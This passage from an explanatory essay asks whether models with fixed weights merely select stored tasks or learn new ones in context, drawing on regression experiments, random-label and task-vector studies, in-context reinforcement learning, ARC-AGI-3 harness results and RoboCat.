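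The margin by which a network beats lookup is better evidence, since it measures what the network adds to the stored demonstrations. But its size depends on how good the lookup is. Grachev and colleagues had a success rate of around 90% when they averaged over several neighbours, but only 78.6% when they copied the nearest demonstration, as Retrieve and Play does. Part of REGENT's lead could also come from using more neighbours, because its network uses 19 and plain lookup uses one.

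A model can also beat lookup without any experience of acting. Xu and colleagues took a network trained only to predict values in tables of numbers and gave it one robot demonstration as a table, with a row for each moment. With its weights fixed, the network succeeded in 62.7% of attempts on LIBERO and 49.3% on Meta-World. A tuned nearest-neighbour lookup using the same table managed 40.1% and 14.1%. The lookup couldn't infer a rule from examples. In the paddle game, such a rule might be to move towards the ball, which gives the right press at (2, 4). Xu and colleagues didn't test the full REGENT, so it isn't clear how much of its margin over lookup comes from inferring rules and how much comes from the 145 environments.

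### Who supplies the demonstrations

In all of these tests, people chose the new task, obtained expert recordings of it and loaded them. REGENT may need no finetuning, but like plain lookup, it does not determine what it learns next.

Choosing the recordings also takes more work than it seems. *RICL* (2025) brought REGENT's kind of retrieval to large pretrained robot models, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of it in *Similar Is Not Useful*. When they pooled demonstrations of two tasks set in the same scene, picking the most similar ones found the right task no more often than chance. Even when they used only the right task's demonstrations, the success rate was 55.7% with the five most similar and 55.5% with five random ones. It rose to 66.4% with five chosen for how much they had helped in earlier trials. Finding those five took 600 trial runs per task, which the researchers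 designed and ran. A system that ran such trials itself would be directing part of its own adaptation, even with its weights fixed.

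## When a prompt selects a known task and when it teaches a new one

The practitioner who compared Gato to a cloud drive said that prompting it is like picking a file. One could say the same of any model that takes on a task from a few examples while its weights stay fixed. The examples might only help the model find a skill it stored in training, or they might supply a rule that training never covered. Scores on everyday tasks rarely show which is happening, because nobody has a list of what a large model stored. The cleanest evidence comes from a small artificial problem where the researchers wrote that list themselves.

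### Two ways to predict a straight line

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. With a single input, a task is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is all there is to know about it. The network receives some points from the line, each an input $x$ with its output $y$, followed by an $x$ whose $y$ is missing, and it has to fill in the $y$. With several inputs, the task is a list of slopes $w$, one for each input, and every point satisfies

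$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

The training data came from a finite list of tasks, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$. This list is a library, and there is a formula for the best possible way to use it. After $k$ examples, the Bayesian estimator restricted to the training tasks predicts with the slopes

$$\hat w_{\text{lib}} = p_1 w^{(1)} + \dots + p_M w^{(M)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}}{e^{-E_1/(2\sigma^2)} + \dots + e^{-E_M/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

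Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of stored task $i$, the sum of $(y - w^{(i)}\cdot x)^2$ over the $k$ examples. Each stored task gets a share $p_i$ that depends on how well it fits the examples, and the shares add up to 1. This is a library with a selector, although the selector blends several entries until one fits the examples clearly better than the others.

The other ideal predictor is ridge regression, which is the best choice when a new task could have any slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution:

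$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$$

Here each row of $X$ is the input of one example, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples while pulling the answer towards zero, and this pull has less effect as examples accumulate. The formula contains no stored task, so ridge regression can serve as a model of a general learner.

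Suppose there is one input, the library contains only the slopes 0 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and the true slope is 3. Suppose also that every example happens to be $x = 1$, $y = 3$. After one example, slope 0 has missed by 3 and slope 1 has missed by 2, so slope 1 gets the share

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-4.5} + e^{-2}} \approx 0.92$$

and the selector's estimate is also 0.92. Ridge regression gives $3/(1+1) = 1.5$. With more examples the two move apart:

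| Examples | Selector's estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The selector's estimate always lies between the lowest and highest stored slopes, because its shares are positive and add up to 1. Extra examples only concentrate the shares on the stored slope closest to the true one.

If the true slope lies between the stored ones, the selector is much harder to detect. Suppose the true slope is 0.6 and every example is at $x = 1$, $y = 0.6$. After four examples the selector's estimate is 0.60 and ridge's is 0.48, so a test that stopped there would wrongly suggest that the selector had learned the task and ridge hadn't. But the selector's estimate drifts to 0.88 after 20 examples and 0.99 after 50, because slope 1 fits slightly better than slope 0. By then ridge's estimate is 0.59. A blend of stored answers can look like a new one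 when there are few examples, so tests with long prompts are more informative.

### How many training tasks it takes

In the main experiments by Raventós and colleagues, each task had eight slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise variance was 0.25, and prompts had up to 16 examples. Each network trained on 128 million prompts, each with fresh points from a task on the list. The team varied the number of tasks on the list and tested each network on tasks that weren't on it.

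No predictor can beat the selector on average on the training tasks, so if training fully succeeded at its objective, it would turn every network into a selector, however long the list. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the selector closely, so they did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that kernel regression, a simpler method, reached the same end point on a list of 16 tasks, where its error fell to that of the memorising solution.

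With longer lists, the transformers did better than the selector on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000) by training for longer on the same list. Below the threshold, the extra training moved a network's predictions towards the selector's. Above it, the extra training moved them towards those of ridge regression, even though the selector would still have scored better on the finite list. Just above the threshold, the networks were about as good as ridge regression on new tasks, including ones halfway between two training tasks.

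Imprecise storage doesn't seem to fully explain the network's performance on new tasks. A network that can't store 30,000 tasks precisely might cover the gaps between them by blurring each one. The team tested this by replacing each stored task in the selector with a small cloud of nearby tasks, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The blurred selector beat the original, but the network beat both. The number of tasks needed also grew slowly, from around $2^{14}$ with eight slopes to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32, whereas a library would need exponentially more entries to cover the larger space.

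A prompt sometimes selects a task the network already knows and sometimes teaches it a new one. Which of these happens can differ between networks of the same design, depending on what they trained on. The threshold between the two, measured in training tasks, isn't fixed. It was lower for a smaller network, which crossed it between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered it, but somewhat reduced accuracy.

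The tasks in this experiment were "new" only in a narrow sense. The test slopes were unfamiliar but came from the same distribution as the training slopes, and there was no reason to expect the networks to become good at fitting curves. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of the training tasks by something other than their number. They found that with enough diversity, a transformer generalises beyond the training distribution to the whole space of linear tasks, and they saw similar transitions in nonlinear regression. The test tasks still can't be totally unrelated to the training tasks, which *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) puts down to there being "no free lunch". *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats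 picking the right task and generalising to unseen ones as separate abilities, and reports a trade-off in designing the training data.

Gato's failure to benefit from demonstrations of new tasks would fit a network on the side of such a threshold where prompts only select known tasks, but nobody knows how to convert a threshold counted in slopes into a number of Atari games.

### Few-shot prompts and random labels

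*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it without finetuning. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting.

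The examples in a TriviaQA prompt are other questions with their answers, so they don't normally contain the fact needed to answer the next question. GPT-3 must have had most of those facts in its weights, and the examples probably helped it to produce them in the right form. Brown and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether few-shot prompting taught GPT-3 new tasks from scratch or let it recognise tasks from training, and that the answer probably varied from task to task. They thought that translation had to come from training, and that unscrambling words and using invented words seemed the most likely cases of learning something new.

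In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took prompts of 16 examples, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and replaced the labels with random ones. If the model learns the task from the pairing of reviews and labels, its performance should collapse. They tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model in two ways, which they count as 12 models.

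Scores usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a further test on fewer datasets, labels that were always wrong preserved 92% to 100% of the benefit of having examples in three of the four reported cases. The exception was GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, which lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes did more harm. For models that predict the label directly, swapping the labels for random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. The examples evidently indicated the kind of text and the allowed answers, while the predictions relied on associations the models already had with words like "great" and "dull", so the prompt came close to just selecting a known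 task.

Min and colleagues conclude that their models didn't learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels from the examples, but did if it also includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. The result has limits. GPT-J's score dropped by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases, which can't be seen in the averages, and they cite later work in which systematically reversed labels lowered classification scores substantially.

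One model, MetaICL, lost less than a point when given random labels. It had received extra training on many tasks in the same format, with examples followed by a question. Min and colleagues suspect that this training mostly encouraged the model to use the format and ignore how inputs are paired with labels, which is harder to use. Evidently, training a model on such prompts does not guarantee that it will learn from the examples in them.

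### Recognising a task and learning one

Tests with random labels show how well a model does without the right pairing of inputs and labels, but not how well it could do if that pairing were all it had to go on. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, therefore separated two abilities. Task recognition means identifying the task from the inputs and labels, without using which label goes with which input, and then applying what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs.

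They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- In the normal version, the examples have their correct labels and ordinary wording.
- In the random version, the wording is the same but somebody has shuffled in random labels, so only recognition can help.
- In the abstract version, the prompt contains no description of the task, and arbitrary symbols replace the labels. Positive reviews might be "1" and negative ones "0" in one prompt and the reverse in the next, so the model has to use the pairs.

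The models came from three families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Recognition hardly depended on size. With eight examples and random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 beat chance by around 10 points, and larger models or more examples raised scores on the random version only a little. Scores on the abstract version rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. They were mostly below the random-version scores with small models or few examples, but well above them with the largest models and 32 examples. The largest GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to do as well with invented labels as with the real ones.

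This explains much of the earlier result, since most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models with up to 13 billion weights. Their models were probably too small to show much task learning, and all are tiny or old by 2026 standards.

Swapping the labels in a sentiment task, so that glowing reviews count as "negative", is the verbal counterpart of swapping the buttons on a game controller. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such a test by Wei and colleagues. Small models kept using the words in their established meanings, while larger ones adjusted to the new mapping if they had enough examples. A model that could only select the sentiment task it already knew would have kept calling glowing reviews positive. Pan and colleagues note that, in the same work, instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests,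 strengthened models' reliance on the established meanings more than their ability to learn new ones.

The large models learn a new but modest mapping in these tests. They already distinguish praise from complaint, and they learn a new name for each from the prompt. Results were weaker for harder distinctions, such as whether one sentence implies another, where scores on the abstract version rose much less with model size. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be connecting the pattern in the prompt to concepts from training, which would make task learning "an advanced form" of recognition.

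The two abilities can also compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during training and found that stronger competition between them was associated with worse performance from examples in the prompt.

### A task as a vector inside the network

DeepMind's plot showed task clusters, but not whether Gato used them to choose what to do. Researchers have intervened in language models to answer the same question, and the results suggest that these models do something much like selecting a task.

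Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which a model should reply "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved its internal values at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the values at the arrow with the saved ones. If the saved values represent the task, the model should name the colour of corn.

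Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, the procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in view. With neither examples nor saved values, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The saved values could also override the examples. When the prompt's examples gave the next letter of the alphabet but the researchers inserted the values for capitalizing a letter, the model gave the capital 77% of the time.

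Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar mechanism by a different route. They looked for the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that mattered most for passing on the task. In GPT-J, ten heads out of 448 were enough. Adding up the average outputs of these heads gave one vector per task. On six tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, inserting the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These figures count only questions that the model gets right with ten examples.)

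Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in a computer program, because it triggers a procedure but doesn't carry it out. This must be true for capitals, because a vector computed from a few examples can't contain the capitals of countries that weren't among them, so those must be in the weights.

But a compact vector doesn't prove that the network merely selects a known task. Ridge regression also reduces its examples to a short list of numbers, the slopes $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}$, and then applies them to the next input. Hendel and colleagues have this comparison in mind when they describe their vector as the parameters of a rule. A network is learning rather than selecting if its vector can represent rules outside the training data. These experiments don't test that, because they used familiar tasks with one-word answers. One vector also may not capture everything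 the examples contribute. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports better accuracy on two models of about this size when researchers insert a vector at every arrow in the prompt rather than only at the last.

### Patterns, laws and rulebooks that training did not contain

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tried to rule out memorised tasks by building prompts from randomly chosen tokens. In one task, each example is a string of these tokens followed by a repeat of the token in a fixed position, say the second, and the model has to repeat the token in that position for a new string. Such strings are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data. They ran these tests on Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, with copies saved at different stages of training.

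The models could pick up and continue the patterns, so they were doing more than repeating memorised text. But they performed worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, whereas a program that copies the second item would work equally well however common the item is. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models don't implement an independent symbolic algorithm either. This result doesn't settle the dispute about files, because the strings were new but the models could have learned to return an item from a given position by training on ordinary text.

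*CL-bench* (2026) uses much richer material. Its prompts supply the laws of a fictional legal system for the model to apply, a large body of experimental data from which it must work out the governing laws, or intricate operating procedures for it to follow. The best model tested for the benchmark's release in February 2026 solved 23.7% of the tasks. Laboratories have released considerably stronger models since, so the best current score is probably higher. Even 23.7% is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt can only select a task the model already knows, because training could not have taught the model laws that were invented for the test.

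The benchmark paper distinguishes its tasks from learning by examples, and describes the prompt as supplying new knowledge while the model supplies the reasoning. In the drive analogy, the user adds a new document and the model opens it with software it already had. Whether that counts as learning a task or only as reading depends on how much of the task is in the document. An unfamiliar statute is mostly content to be read. A law of physics that the model has to infer from measurements is much closer to the slope in the regression problem, because no sentence in the prompt states it.

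Longer context windows let researchers repeat the few-shot experiments with hundreds or thousands of examples. Min and colleagues had seen little improvement beyond eight. *Learning to Focus* (2025), which tests a modified form of attention, reports that accuracy keeps rising with more examples on datasets with many labels, such as Banking77, which sorts bank customers' queries into 77 categories. We would expect this from a model that learns the task from the prompt, but a model that only recognises a known task would improve too, because a short prompt can't show every category even once. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) observes that earlier work on such long prompts mostly used classification tasks that involve little reasoning, so there is least evidence about the tasks where learning a new rule would be most interesting.

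Xu and colleagues' network for tables of numbers is the clearest example outside language. It can't have had a stored policy for the robot arm it controlled. It had presumably learned to fit a rule to a table, as the regression networks had learned to fit a line.

### A library that can recombine its entries

Someone who thinks prompts only select stored skills can still argue that a model can combine those skills to do tasks it was never trained on. If a model has 600 stored skills and can run any three in a row, it can carry out $600^3$, or 216 million, different procedures, almost none of which appeared in its training. A test of a few hundred "new" tasks might include only tasks that these combinations already cover.

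There is some evidence that language models do combine skills in this way. Todd and colleagues found that adding the vectors of simple tasks sometimes produces a vector for a more complex one. A vector for taking the last item of a list and one for naming a country's capital might add up to a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) assumes that training data is a mixture of hidden tasks, and proves that a model can efficiently pick up tasks in that mixture from a prompt, more by identifying them than by learning them. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to long tasks outside the training data, provided that some plan breaks the task into steps that training did cover.

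The regression problem suggests that such a system can be learning, not just appearing to learn. Given eight training tasks, none of them a weighted sum of the others, every possible task with eight slopes is a weighted sum of those eight, so a library of eight entries is enough to build any answer. The selector fails because its weights must be positive and add up to 1, and they settle on a single entry. Without that restriction, the weights could be chosen to fit the examples, and the true slope of 3 would be three times the stored slope of 1. Fitting weights this freely is regression, so recombining stored skills becomes the same process as learning a new rule.

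The practitioner's comparison therefore fits some networks better than others. It fits a regression network trained on 64 tasks and a small language model that ignores its labels. It doesn't fit a network that keeps getting closer to a rule that matches none of its stored tasks. That network is a reasonable candidate for doing "the equivalent" of finetuning, although people still chose the task and wrote the examples in all these experiments.

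For large language models, it is often impossible to tell whether a prompt selects a known task or teaches a new one. Raventós and colleagues could compare their network with the ideal selector because they knew all the training tasks. They point out that it isn't clear how to divide a corpus of ordinary text into tasks, let alone count them. Brown and colleagues had noticed that it is also unclear which skills people learn from scratch and which they adapt from earlier demonstrations.

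## Learning a new task by acting in it, with the weights fixed

In the experiments with prompts, people wrote all the examples that the models learned from. Someone starting an unfamiliar video game usually has no examples, so they learn by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. A network with fixed weights could in principle do the same, because each attempt and its result enter the context window and can influence the next attempt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. If it works on tasks that training didn't cover, people no longer need to finetune the network for each new task, or even show it what to do.

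### Imitating a learner instead of an expert

Gato imitated experts that had mostly finished learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate programs that were still learning. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch on each of many tasks and saved the whole history, from the first aimless moves to near-perfect play. They then trained one transformer to predict every action in those histories by minimising

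$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it, including the rewards. This is behaviour cloning again, except that the history reaches back over several complete attempts.

Suppose a learning program is searching a dark room, and two attempts ago it found the goal in one corner. On its next attempt, it is a little more likely to head for that corner. To predict that move, a network has to find the reward in the program's history and work out how a learner would respond to it. A network that can do this for thousands of histories has learned to improve, and when it acts for itself, it uses its own attempts as the history.

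One test, Dark Key-to-Door, takes place on a 9-by-9 grid. The player sees only its own coordinates. It earns a point for stepping on an invisible key and another for then reaching an invisible door, and each attempt lasts 50 steps. There are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to place the key and door, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The network started each test with an empty context and reached near-optimal play on mostly new placements. In a 3D maze seen through camera images, it came within 13% of RL², an older method that Laskin and colleagues used as an approximate upper limit. It also needed less experience than the programs it had imitated, though their final scores were slightly higher.

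The team also trained the same kind of network on expert play alone, which made it their closest counterpart to Gato. It failed to explore or learn in most of the environments. When they filled its context with mediocre play, it continued at about that level, while the network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Near-optimal learning required a context window that covered two to four attempts.

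Like the expert-trained network, Gato trained mostly on competent play, and Gato's sequences contained no rewards. This similarity suggests that a longer context window might have let Gato copy a demonstration but would not have taught it to improve with practice. The comparison is only tentative, though, because the expert-trained network was tested in very simple environments.

A drive of stored policies would also manage the dark room, but it would need 81 files, each of which walks to one square, and a script that runs them in pairs until the score goes up. That script would be learning by trial and error, which is much more than recognising a game and launching the matching file.

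Another test checked whether the network had learned how to search or just where the rewards usually were. The network had to choose repeatedly among ten slot-machine arms. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The network did nearly as well as the standard search algorithm it had imitated, so it hadn't just memorised that odd-numbered arms were usually better.

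### Repeated trials at billions of tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, by reinforcement learning in XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the tasks. Each task has a goal, a layout and rules about objects. For example, one rule replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them.

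AdA learned to adapt because it got repeated trials at the same task. Each training episode gave it between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory. Discovering a hidden rule in one trial could therefore help it in later ones, so training could strengthen useful exploration as well as good play. After training, the weights stayed fixed and only the memory changed.

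The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so software kept selecting the ones where AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. AdA did much better with these tasks than with randomly sampled ones. AdA's performance therefore influenced what it practised, but only through a selection rule that people had written.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator and compared its reward with that of a copy finetuned on those tasks. When AdA got more trials, its score on the last trial improved on over 80% of the tasks. It kept improving in tests with up to 13 trials, although it had seen only six in training. On one hand-designed task, where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried out combinations in its first trials and then refined the solution it had found. With eight trials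 at this task, a few minutes of practice held in memory, it did nearly as well as the finetuned copy.

People also played 30 of the hand-designed tasks, and AdA improved about as quickly as they did. The players reported lag, so the comparison probably favors AdA somewhat. They could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA probably had little chance to learn about them. AdA also adapted better after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, much as the regression networks needed enough training tasks before they could learn new slopes.

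### Games that come without instructions

AdA and the imitated learners trained on tasks closely related to those in their tests. The ARC Prize Foundation instead built a benchmark to test general-purpose models that had not been prepared for its games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, of which 25 are public and 110 private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. At release, the model was told only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and how to submit a move. It had to work out what the keys did, what the objects were and what counted as winning.

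A key may therefore do something different in each game, as with the swapped buttons. The designers also tried to stop solutions from carrying over between games. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A drive of programs for the public games should be of little use on the private ones, but it can be perfect on the public games themselves. The Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human solutions.

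The score depends on how many moves a system takes to complete each level. If a typical person takes $h$ moves and the system takes $a$, the system scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115%. On a level that takes people 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels have more weight, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A system that matched people on the first three levels of a six-level game and then got stuck would score $6/21$, or about 29%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves, however long they take.

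The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who played at a testing centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that $h$ was originally the number of moves the second-best player took on a level. It is now the median number of moves among players who completed the level.

momom2, a forum user who read the technical paper, complained that this procedure more or less guarantees a high human score, and called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking". The complaint has some merit. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. On the public games, they completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would get. But whether a system can learn a game with its weights fixed doesn't depend on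 how the human baseline is defined.

### How the scores rose from 0.50% to 99.9%

The best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the benchmark. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI examined Sol's games and concluded in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness caused much of the model's difficulty.

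Sol reasons privately before it answers, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed both settings, so that its harness kept the private reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (compaction). With the same weights, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much output.

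In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Model | Context management | Games | Score |
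|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's usual harness | Private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's usual harness | Private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's usual harness | Private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's usual harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, context compacted | Public | 38.3% |

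The private games here are the 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. They are harder than the public ones, so Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that it had overtaken Opus 5.

Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned during play. It developed a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved, but Astra did not.

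ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much simpler than most real problems. Astra may also have been trained on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers had trained earlier models on data from the previous ARC benchmarks, perhaps incidentally, and warns that training on many similar games could raise scores on this one. If Astra had such training, it would be closer to AdA than the benchmark's designers intended, though it would still have had to work out the rules of each private game by playing.

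### What the harness contributes

The same weights scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the model may not be what adapts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

Some harnesses contain part of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of a Duke University harness whose designers had worked on three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Its designers had evidently done some of the adapting themselves when they wrote its strategies.

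The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made a similar distinction in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that all users of a provider's interface can turn on.

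TNW's headline therefore goes too far. With its reasoning kept and its context compacted, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with similar help. Most of that difference must come from the model. The harness also matters a great deal, because it determines how much of what the model has worked out is still available on the next move. A model that lost everything after each move couldn't learn a game, however well it reasoned.

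Astra's results with the Standard harness hint at this. It scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none. Without private reasoning, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept, though this is a guess.

The context window played the same role in the 2022 experiments, where learning appeared only when the window was long enough. AdA's memory is part of its network, so nobody had reason to ask whether the network or its harness was adapting. Astra adapts if we count its context as part of the system, which then passes the test of changing its behaviour when its actions have different effects. Its weights alone don't adapt, because they stay the same throughout a game.

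People still design most harnesses. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness also controls tools, planning and calls to the model, and that the benchmark leaves these choices open. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Opus 5's score to 99.95%. The company reported this figure itself, presumably for the public games, since outside developers don't have access to the private ones. High scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning, because replayed human solutions score 100%.

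### What remains of the comparison with a drive

The script on the practitioner's drive would find no matching file for one of the private games. Astra also starts without a policy for that game, but it can finish the game without a demonstration, a finetuning run or a strategy written by a person. The claim that a person has to finetune the system for each new task is therefore false for games of this size. So is the claim that using such a model is just picking a file, because there was no policy for that game to pick.

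In one setup, Astra wrote new files, using a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run its own code. ARC Prize reports that in a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. In the practitioner's terms, it was adding specialists to the drive while it played. This tested the model together with its tools, which people who took the human tests did not have.

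The criticism about autonomy still applies. People chose the games, started the runs and paid for the training that made this kind of learning possible. AdA trained for 100 billion steps before it could adapt to a new task in minutes. Astra decides how to explore a game, but not which games to learn or whether to keep practising.

These systems also lose what they learn. The network trained on learning histories keeps only its most recent steps in context, and AdA's memory is cleared at the end of each episode. *VISTA* (2026) describes the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game as sharing basic mechanics, so what a system learns on one level helps it on the next. But unless somebody saves Astra's notes, Astra has to start a second run of the same game by finding out again what the keys do. On the Provider Adapter's figures, that would cost roughly another 340 dollars. A finetuned network would still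 have the skill, and the drive would still hold it if somebody had added a file for the game.

The model's weights are unchanged after a thousand games, so the practice doesn't improve its play in the next game. To turn that practice into a lasting skill in the network, a person or a program has to save the game records, choose which ones to train on and start a finetuning run.

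## Who runs the finetuning: RoboCat and AI agents that train models

Launching a training run is only one of the decisions involved in finetuning. To turn a network that fails at game 601 into one that plays it well, somebody or something has to:

1. notice the failure, by seeing that the network plays the game badly
2. choose the goal, such as a high score or a finished level
3. obtain data, whether from an expert, the internet or the network's own attempts
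4. set up training, which means picking a method, its settings and the hardware
5. judge the result, including whether the network has lost any old skills
6. deploy it, by putting the new weights in place of the old ones.

Gato's critics complained that a person had to finetune it, but they did not distinguish between the six decisions involved. Researchers have since handed some of these decisions to AI systems. DeepMind's RoboCat, a robotics model, collected part of its own training data. More recently, language-model agents have begun to finetune other models.

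### RoboCat's practice sessions

DeepMind presented RoboCat in June 2023, about a year after Gato. It controls robot arms with a network of the same basic design and size as Gato's, but it learned to act from robot data alone. A person specifies the task with a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. According to *RoboCat*, the network's context window covers only about three timesteps, too few to hold a demonstration, so learning a new task requires changing the weights.

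According to DeepMind's announcement of *RoboCat*, operators first steer an arm through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task. Engineers finetune RoboCat on these to produce a specialist model, which practises the task about 10,000 times on average. The engineers then add the demonstrations and practice episodes to the existing training data and train a new generalist on all of it.

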